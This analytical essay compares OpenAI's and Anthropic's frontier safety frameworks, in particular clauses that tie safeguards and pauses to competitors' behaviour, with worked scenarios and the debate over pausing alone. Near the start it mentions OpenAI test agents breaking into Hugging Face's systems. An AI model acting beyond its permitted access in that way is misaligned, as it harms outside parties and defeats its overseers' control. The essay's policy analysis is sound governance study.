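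Switching is irrelevant when the danger comes from the model itself. If two companies each have a model that might attack computer systems on its own initiative, better control of either model reduces the total danger, whatever the other company does. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A competitor's poor containment would not have made that break-in any less harmful. OpenAI's clause covers all three kinds of ability, including self-improvement, and doesn't distinguish safeguards against misbehaving models from safeguards against malicious users, though the marginal-risk argument gives much better support for relaxing the latter.

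### Could two companies drag each other down?

Suppose two companies adopt OpenAI's clause, and a single score measures how protective their safeguards are. Company A scores 90 and company B scores 80. If the other conditions are met, A may lower its score to 81. B can't then use A's reduction to justify lowering its own score, because B would have to be more protective than A, which would mean raising its score to at least 82.

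The same holds for any number of companies. A company that lowers its safeguards must still keep them stronger than those of the rival it cites, so the clause never reduces the lowest level of protection in the industry. This prevents an endless downward spiral, provided that everyone measures protection correctly and in the same way.

The requirement to keep safeguards more protective than the rival's still lets other companies drop almost to the level of the worst one. If nine developers score 90 on safeguards and the tenth scores 10, the requirement allows all nine to drop to 11. When the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective, and only the condition about overall risk limits how far a company can relax its own.

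Real safeguards also don't have a single score. The next example, again with invented numbers, uses two: the share of dangerous requests a model refuses in tests, and the share of high-risk customers whose identity the company checks. A thinks refusals matter more, and B thinks identity checks do.

| | A: refusals | A: identity checks | B: refusals | B: identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
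| A adjusts | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| B adjusts | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| A adjusts again | 70% | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| B adjusts again | 70% | 10% | 40% | 20% |

A has more refusals than B in every row, and B has more identity checks than A, so each can sincerely claim to be the more protective company. By the end, both safeguards are far weaker at both companies. Each company would have had to announce two adjustments and conclude each time that the overall risk had not risen meaningfully. Those requirements might have stopped them, but the floor alone would not have.

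The comparison is difficult even for one safeguard. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that use jailbreaks to seek help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are comparable because OpenAI used the same tests for both models, but a rival's model that refused 95 percent of requests on easier tests might be less protected. OpenAI said it was working with others in the industry on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would make it easier to check a developer's claim to be more protective. The LessWrong post also described it as very unclear how much assurance OpenAI's misuse safeguards had to give in the first place.

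### The criticism and OpenAI's answer

The clause drew criticism within a day. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted OpenAI's statement that it may adjust its requirements and reported two hostile reactions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety statements were "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions.

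Neither man, as quoted, discussed the conditions attached to the clause. OpenAI had anticipated the charge and says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The two-company example suggests that this answer is partly right. The condition can stop companies from undercutting each other, but OpenAI could still lower its safeguards a long way towards those of a reckless competitor.

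Marcus's objection is harder to answer because it holds even without a spiral. Before April 2025, OpenAI's promise depended on its own models and safeguards, but it now also depends on what its least careful competitor does.

Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, not because of the clause. He added that he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

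The clause could also deter rivals from dropping their safeguards. A company that considers doing so to gain customers knows that OpenAI might follow and take away the advantage. OpenAI might also say publicly that someone has behaved recklessly. This argument would be more persuasive if OpenAI had to name the company and explain what it had done wrong, but the clause allows OpenAI to announce an adjustment without saying who caused it.

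### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause. Doing so would require a public acknowledgement, and OpenAI gave a different justification when it prepared to release its first Critical model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity but that the model's own safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and it did not point to a rival's release. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened those safeguards. In November, OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

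This is good evidence about the formal clause but weaker evidence about the ordinary review. The Safety Advisory Group could have considered rivals' models when it judged either release, and outsiders might not know.

OpenAI's separate legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, does not contain the clause, and its promise about deployment makes no exception for what competitors do. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI might therefore be able to show, as the clause requires, that weaker safeguards would hardly change the chance of thousands of deaths, and still breach the framework because those safeguards made a smaller disaster too likely. It could still argue that a rival's release had changed which risks were acceptable, but it would have to make that argument under a document that regulators can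 enforce.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI will keep the clause. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), used the milder word "evolve". It described a framework that would combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and release, and did not mention the clause on rivals.

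OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the 2025 framework by late November, so the clause is probably still in force. The company's *Safety* news page listed no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and the company was still using the Critical rating when it released GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also seems to have reached the Critical level under the 2025 text, although it had expected to update the framework first.

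To use the clause, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards are not comparable. But in *People must remain in control of the future*, published later, at the end of November, OpenAI wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". By its own account, then, it often lacks the information it would need, except when a competitor's product is obviously poorly protected.

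### The clause in the test scenario

Under OpenAI's framework, if developer A's model has reached the High threshold in month 0 and A has the required security, A can keep training but can't release the model until the misuse safeguards are ready in month 9. If the model has reached the Critical threshold, A must also stop development, and its four-month lead starts to shrink.

B reaches the same ability in month 4 but keeps its model in-house. A might try to use the clause now, because the framework's trigger includes systems that a rival has developed but not released. For a High model, this would probably fail even if A knew about B's work. A's own rules require misuse safeguards only before release, so B is not yet doing anything those rules would forbid. For a Critical model, developing it without safeguards would count, but A would have to confirm from outside B that this had happened.

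When B releases its model in month 6, A can buy access, test it and confirm that the safeguards are missing. If the tests take a month, A could announce an adjustment and release its own model in month 7, two months early. The floor would hardly constrain A, because B has no safeguards and A has already spent seven months building its own.

A still has to judge that its release would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. If the danger is that customers will misuse the model, and B's model is just as capable and open to everyone, A can reasonably make that judgment. If the danger is that the model will act on its own, B's release does little to support that judgment, and A should wait until month 9.

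B couldn't use the same clause to excuse its release in month 6. A's model is dangerous and unfinished, but A hasn't released it, so B can't claim to be more protective than A while selling a model without safeguards. If B then fixed or withdrew its model in month 8, A would have no stated duty to restore its original requirements, though A's safeguards would be ready a month later anyway.

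## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite: delay only with a clear lead or careful rivals

With version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gave up the general promise to pause that it had kept through four versions. Since 24 February 2026, it has promised to delay its models only if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if every competitor near its level has strong safeguards. Both promises are in a short appendix and cover only models that could greatly speed up research. Anthropic also removed the footnote that let it lower its safeguards because of a reckless rival, though its narrower promises leave much less need for such an exception.

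### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem, which no developer can solve alone because society faces the combined risk from all of them. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to "advance the public benefit", and Anthropic concluded that the world could end up less safe. It gives no evidence in the policy for how much influence a paused developer would lose, or how quickly.

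Anthropic said it had hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform AI laws, according to the announcement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. The company judged that some parts of this plan had worked and others had not. The newspaper reports that Anthropic also pointed to the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

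Another reason Anthropic gave is that it could not yet say in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It now considers lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid". Instead, it asks what a developer should be able to argue about the risk, and to what standard. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes such an argument good. It would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose arguments are adequate.

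### Plans for Anthropic and recommendations for everyone

Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic expects to take regardless of what other companies do from the measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
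| Help better-resourced teams make new kinds | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for stronger attackers |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate research | Carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, and test models' goals and safeguards more thoroughly | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and AI systems with dangerous goals |

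The two columns are closest for known weapons and for sabotage, where Anthropic expects to keep meeting the industry standard but does not guarantee it. They are furthest apart for automated research, where the industry recommendation would limit even the chief executive's ability to misuse a model and would probably require security close to Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against states that try to steal a model's weights. Anthropic plans research towards such security for these models but does not promise to achieve it before training or using them.

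Much of the plan depends on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic intends to be ambitious but achievable. The company says these are "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress. It also says it will try not to weaken goals just because it can't reach them.

One of Anthropic's goals was to become better at finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed this goal in October, almost three months early, after building an automated system and comparing it with the bounties run between April and September. The deadline and stated comparison make this goal easier to check than most safety promises, although Anthropic carried out the comparison itself.

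In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He argues that Anthropic can change it at any time and that "strong argument" is so flexible a term that the policy comes down to trust. This is fair for most of the safeguards, but Anthropic does commit to some procedures, such as publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it makes regardless of competitors.

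### Three commitments about competitors

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". The appendix describes three situations and what the company will do in each.

The first situation, "Anthropic in the lead", applies if Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of what it recommends for the industry, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

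This adopts as policy the idea that a developer with a lead can use it to delay. Under the earlier versions, a pause ended when the safeguards were ready, unless Anthropic used its escape clause. Now a delay can also end when a competitor catches up, even if the safeguards are unfinished.

Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, but it can end the delay once it no longer believes that its lead is significant. It doesn't define "significant" or "soon". An ambiguous rumour about a rival's unreleased model could therefore prevent a delay from starting or end one that had begun.

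In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has developed a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can assess it, and will delay its own highly capable models until it does. This delay has no time limit and would continue even if Anthropic had no lead. But one careless developer near the frontier would release Anthropic from this promise, even if every other developer had excellent safeguards.

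The third situation concerns individual safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better one, and could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match or exceed that standard, but it "will not necessarily delay" in the meantime. This commitment is not limited to highly capable models, so it could matter in ordinary years. For example, if a company published the details of a better jailbreak filter, Anthropic would be under some pressure to adopt it. The cost condition excludes safeguards that are cheap for a rival but would be expensive for Anthropic.

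The next table shows when Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model that it can't yet argue is safe.

| Evidence about competitors | Promise to delay |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Yes, while Anthropic believes its lead is significant |
| Strong evidence that all those close to such a model have strong safeguards | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
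| At least one is close and lacks strong safeguards | No |
| Not enough evidence to tell | No firm promise |

The third row describes the kind of race people usually have in mind when they ask a developer to slow down. For the fourth row, Anthropic says it will often lack the information it needs and will use its best judgement. By contrast, under version 2.0, if Anthropic was unsure whether a model was dangerous, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

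Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should at least follow its own industry recommendations while it is ahead of its rivals. In Appendix A, Anthropic comes close to promising this for highly capable models, but only when its lead is clear and large enough.

### The default before and after

Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

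The two policies could lead to the same decision if everyone agreed about the facts, but they have different defaults. The old promise bound Anthropic unless it publicly changed its policy, with the board's approval, and acknowledged the overall level of risk. Under the new policy, Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has clear evidence about competitors. A company that is busy, uncertain or reluctant will tend to stay with the default.

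Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections. The weakened commitments concern future models. Anthropic turned state-proof security into a recommendation for the industry. It also stopped promising a written case about misaligned goals for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its risk categories without explaining why.

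Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would have left it behind its rivals. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for understating its own contribution to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think is more honest than keeping a commitment the company would not follow.

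Their argument explains why Anthropic dropped a promise it did not expect to keep, but not why Anthropic put so little in its place. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a set level of capability. They think that neither promise would have been much of a burden, and that a rival's behaviour would not have been a good reason to refuse either. They also argue that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

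### What counts as a "highly capable" model

A model is highly capable under version 3.0 if Anthropic concludes that it could do everything a large team of leading researchers does, or make such a team far faster, in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. These fields include energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, for which version 3.0 kept the old AI R&D-5 test of whether a model could fit two years of average progress into one.

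A model would not count as highly capable just because it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. That ability alone would not trigger the two promises to delay, however long Anthropic's lead was.

Anthropic has since rewritten the definition twice. In version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, it explained that it meant twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers, which wouldn't necessarily double progress. Version 3.4 gives an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows 9-fold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so the rate has doubled when effective scale grows 81-fold in one year.

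Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to cross the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

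Because of the second comparison in the second route, a developer could come to depend on AI for half its rate of progress without ever having a highly capable model. Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Anthropic is then advancing twice as fast as it would without AI, but it has not crossed the threshold because it is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, and it sensibly wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

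### Could anyone know that the conditions hold?

Anthropic has more information about its own models than anyone else, and it still finds this threshold hard to judge. Its August 2026 Risk Report put its acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. The estimate is too uncertain for a difference of 0.03 to be a sensible basis for deciding whether a company has to consider stopping.

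Three months after that report, Anthropic changed its answer. Zinner reports that on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published an assessment saying that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Both statements can be true because the second route concerns the pace of progress and lets Anthropic count progress it only expects.

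Anthropic now defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold, but it has declared the threshold met without naming a model that crosses it. This makes it unclear whether the first half of Appendix A's "Anthropic in the lead" condition holds. It holds if the future models Anthropic has in mind are imminent, but not if they are a year away. Zinner notes that the filing did not identify the models or give dates.

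Anthropic's plan for automated research does not require a delay at this point either. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced just before its stock market listing that it had activated part of the policy. This AI-written Swedish news item relays the Financial Times. It does not identify which part Anthropic activated, so it is not evidence that the company applied Appendix A.

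The half of the condition about competitors is harder still, because Anthropic can test a rival's released models but would need clear evidence about the next ones. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports chief executive Dario Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. In October he wrote that Anthropic had probably given up much of "a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. So Anthropic sometimes believes it has a lead worth mentioning, but a lead is much easier to measure after rivals have released their models than to prove in advance. If the usual gap is a few months, a competitor will nearly always develop something similar "soon".

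Anthropic hopes that other developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety, as it intends to. Its work with METR shows the current limits of such demonstrations. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with its researchers for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

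ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. This is a good reason, but every frontier developer could give it. If a rival had copied Appendix A and wanted to know how close Anthropic was, much of the information it needed would be redacted.

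An outside reviewer could solve part of this by seeing everything and publishing only a conclusion. Anthropic requires such a review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for a reader to assess the risk. The reviewer must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and receives a copy of the report with only legally necessary redactions. Appendix A would require the same kind of review at every competitor, which Anthropic can't arrange alone.

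### When the decision rests on other companies' risk

Anthropic can cite the similar risks that competitors already impose as part of its reason for going ahead with a dangerous model. It can do this in its ordinary Risk Report, without an escape clause. Each report must still analyse the absolute risk from Anthropic's models, and the company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even if its models add little to the total.

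If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, it must cover four more subjects:

- How its models and safeguards, present and future, compare with those of relevant competitors.
- How that comparison affected its assessment of the risk.
- What benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier.
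- What it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This gives the Trust more power than it had under the old escape clause, which only required the board to consult it.

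The procedure makes Anthropic's argument visible but sets few limits on it. Anthropic must describe its lobbying but doesn't have to try everything else first, which METR's 2023 clause required. OpenAI's clause requires its safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's, but Anthropic has no such requirement. Anthropic also sets no maximum for the risk it may add. The board and the Trust could refuse a weak argument, but nobody outside the company has been promised that power.

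The timing of approval is also uncertain. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every few months, not with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not expressly require the board and the Trust to approve this analysis. A cautious company would seek their approval before the release, but another might wait until the next report was due.

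### What Anthropic has changed since February

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that Appendix A does not prevent it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment in such cases to make its models safer. In its log of changes, Anthropic wrote that it will "remain free" to pause whenever it considers that appropriate. It described the addition as a clarification, which is accurate because no earlier version had forbidden it to pause. The addition corrects the impression that the appendix lists every case in which Anthropic might pause. But it sets no condition that would require a pause, so Anthropic would not violate it by continuing development or deployment.

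In November, Amodei (2026) made a similar statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on the company's leaders changing their minds, not on what competitors do, and Amodei named no evidence that would change them.

Under version 3.2, of 29 April, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need its approval, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These changes matter most for the marginal-risk procedure, because the Trust would otherwise have to judge Anthropic's argument using only Anthropic's information.

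In version 3.3, of 26 May, Anthropic changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team such as a moderately resourced group with expert support. Now the model must provide more help, standing in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic also reduced the level of harm required, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it or worse.

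Besides the new definition of automated research, version 3.4 reduced the number of employees who must see the full Risk Report. Anthropic had promised to share the unredacted report with all staff who have regular clearance, and now promises to share it with at least 200 people. The rest receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic says a growing workforce makes leaks of its most sensitive information more likely. The change leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version omits something important. In return, Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public report. Version 3.4 appears to be the latest version, and Zinner still linked to it in mid-November.

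### Appendix A in the test scenario

If the dangerous capability in the test scenario is help with making weapons, Appendix A doesn't require developer A to delay. But A has promised ASL-3 protections whatever B does. If those protections will take nine months, A should hold the model back until month 9, although the policy doesn't expressly require a pause. If A already has them and needs the nine months for something stronger, it can release the model in month 0, as long as it extends the ASL-3 protections to the most likely new uses.

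Suppose A's model is highly capable. To start the delay, A must have clear evidence in month 0 that no competitor will soon have such a model, but B is only four months behind. A could reasonably call that "soon" and never start the delay. A could also lack clear evidence either way, in which case the delay wouldn't start either.

If A does accept the duty, the length of the delay depends on what it considers a significant lead. A's lead is L months, its remaining safeguard work will take S months (9 here), and the smallest lead it considers significant is M months. If A stops development while B keeps its pace, the lead shrinks by a month every month and reaches M after L − M months. A's promise therefore lasts for S months or L − M months, whichever is shorter.

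| Smallest lead A considers significant | Promised delay with a 4-month lead | Promised delay with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 9 months |
| 6 months | None | 6 months |

With the four-month lead, the promise always ends before the safeguards are ready. Even if A considers a one-month lead significant, it is free to continue in month 3, with six months of safeguard work left. As under the 2024 escape clause, the board and the Trust would have good reason to reject A's marginal-risk argument until B releases its own model in month 6, because the argument would be weak before that.

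With a twelve-month lead, B reaches the capability in month 12 and releases its model in month 14. A can now much more easily say that no competitor will soon catch up. If a three-month lead still counts as significant, A finishes the safeguards in month 9, makes its argument and resumes while still ahead. If the lead must be at least six months to count, the promise lapses in month 6 with a third of the work unfinished, even though A's original lead was long enough to complete it.

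In the four-month case, A is free to go ahead partly because B is careless. If B had strong safeguards and A had strong evidence of them, the second commitment would require A to match them before going further. If that took until month 9, A would have to wait until then, even though B had caught up in month 4.

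## The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic's rewrite started an argument about whether a developer should ever pause while its rivals carry on, and about the separate question of whether it should promise in advance to do so. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks a lone pause could sometimes be right but opposes promising one. Oliver Habryka, one of his main critics, thinks Anthropic should stop scaling now and campaign for a general pause. But he also calls the old promise unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, as long as people hold the company accountable for breaking it.

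### Karnofsky's case

If the most careful developer stops, less careful ones take over the frontier. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky also doubts that rivals would take a lone pause as a warning. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier (he declines to name them) would see it as an opportunity and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit.

Karnofsky's most original argument concerns what he calls the "grey zone", the period after a company can no longer make a good case that its models are safe but before it can convince others that they are dangerous. Suppose a company's tests leave a 10 percent chance that its model could guide a novice to a working weapon. That is far too high for the company to call the model safe, but a sceptical legislator can truthfully reply that it is probably harmless. Anthropic has been in this grey zone for biological weapons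 since May 2025, and Karnofsky expects such periods to be long.

The people who designed the first policies, including Karnofsky, had imagined a single threshold that a company would reach early enough to avoid imposing much risk, but late enough that campaigning for global action might succeed. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake. A promise to pause whenever safety is in doubt takes effect at the start of the grey zone, when the company has the least evidence to show others. He thinks a company that paused then would look deluded, and that others would dismiss its warning as a false alarm.

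He also thinks a company has more influence while it is winning. He writes that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, since nobody can say it only wants to stop because it is losing. Events later in 2026 give this some support. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed Dario Amodei's September call to slow the frontier. But a leader can use this argument to justify staying in front for as long as it likes, because its offer will always be more credible next month if it is still ahead.

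Finally, Karnofsky thinks a binding promise can commit a company to the wrong act. Whether a lone pause would do any good depends on the political climate, what evidence the company can show and who would find it persuasive. He doubts that anyone can turn these factors into a trigger years ahead. He has a private document on the circumstances that would call for a lone pause, and may adapt it for publication. Habryka urged him to publish it. Even a non-binding list would let outsiders see whether those circumstances had arrived. Without one, they can't tell whether a company is waiting for the right moment or will never pause.

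### A pause as a warning

Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that it might have prompted others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is unacceptably high and then justifies releasing the model anyway.

AI companies often warn about their own technology, and cynics can dismiss the warnings as advertising for how powerful the products are. A pause is harder to dismiss this way because it costs the company money, and few companies would stop selling a product to advertise it. But a pause shows only that the company is sincere, and Karnofsky worries that people will think it sincere but mistaken. A legislator who suspects hype would therefore learn a good deal from a pause, while one who already considers Anthropic over-anxious would learn almost nothing.

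A pause may also be a weaker warning if the company promised it in advance, because observers can attribute it to the promise when they would otherwise most likely attribute it to the danger. Habryka wants Anthropic to stop but thinks the old policy would be the wrong reason to do so, because it would look as if the company had taken itself out of the race with a foolish promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

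Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" may one day be the best option. The disagreement is mainly about whether audiences would respond to uncertain evidence, and little is known about that. Before Amodei's September call, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a company can't cite the lack of demand for a slowdown unless it has been calling for one itself, and that Anthropic's leaders had not done so.

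### What a promise is worth if its author can delete it

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe its maker will follow through. By this definition, Anthropic's old promise was credible to many readers, even though the company could revise it. The dispute is over whether those readers had good reason to believe Anthropic would keep it.

Much of the argument concerns an exchange from before the rewrite. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered sharply that the conditions were very clear and quoted the promise. After the rewrite, Hubinger maintained that his answer had been correct because the policy did set out the conditions, and that whether Anthropic might later change them was a separate matter. Habryka compared this to a website's operators assuring a worried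 user that their privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then a week later invoking the clause that lets them change the policy and sending the messages to strangers.

Hubinger's literal reading is defensible, but the word "actually" suggests that the critic wanted to know what Anthropic would do. Habryka also points out that the prediction market he and Hubinger had set up on the question made no exception for Anthropic changing its policy.

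Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and it took a year of effort. The policy was therefore hard to change, but the obstacles were inside the company, and the people relying on the promise had no say.

It is uncertain how much they relied on it. Habryka says people told him it was vital to stay ahead of China. When he replied that China would steal the weights, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. He thinks such people made serious strategic mistakes as a result. Another commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had discussed this level of security with funders and policy specialists and never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy.

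Habryka also guesses that about 60 percent of the talent and money in AI safety went into plans built on conditional commitments, including the tests that would trigger the commitments. Karnofsky answers that testing for dangerous capabilities began before the commitments and has other uses. He adds that most people in the field work on neither the tests nor the commitments, though no one in the exchange offers data.

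Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. He adds that almost nobody, even among those who want a pause, thinks the company should stop merely because it once said it would. But he believes that it broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make later agreements harder, among companies and with governments. He also thinks the policy has changed in substance, because the old escape clause was a response to a reckless rival, whereas Anthropic is now prepared to cross a dangerous threshold first.

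Karnofsky is frustrated that people treat any loosening of the policy as dishonourable, and would like them to judge each change on its merits. Mowshowitz replies that the anger was the enforcement mechanism. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. A voluntary promise carries no fine, so if the public accepts any decent reason for dropping one, a company can break it without penalty and a doubtful rival learns nothing from it. At least one Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he and many colleagues deserved criticism for presenting the commitments as more ironclad than now seems wise.

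### Three situations that call for different promises

Critics also fear that Anthropic's change will encourage rivals to drop their own promises, and two rivals rewrote their policies within weeks. Karnofsky thinks little is lost, because a company that made the promise to look good would abandon it anyway once it became hard to keep. He argues that such a company may as well admit this early. Whether a rival responds to a promise, or to its removal, depends on the rival's motives.

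The next three tables use invented scores for developers A and B, where higher is better and A's score comes first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, although each would prefer both stopping to both continuing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A promises to stop unconditionally, B continues and scores 4 while A scores 0. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that in this game no unconditional promise by one side leads to mutual cooperation. A conditional promise can, because if A offers to stop only under an enforceable agreement that also stops B, B gets 3 for signing and 1 for refusing. The agreement must be enforceable because B could gain a point by cheating once A has stopped. Kalai and colleagues worked out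 a general scheme of such conditional promises in 2010, but it requires each side to reveal the rule it will follow, which may be impractical.

In an assurance game, each side would rather stop than continue if it could be sure the other was stopping.

| Assurance game | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

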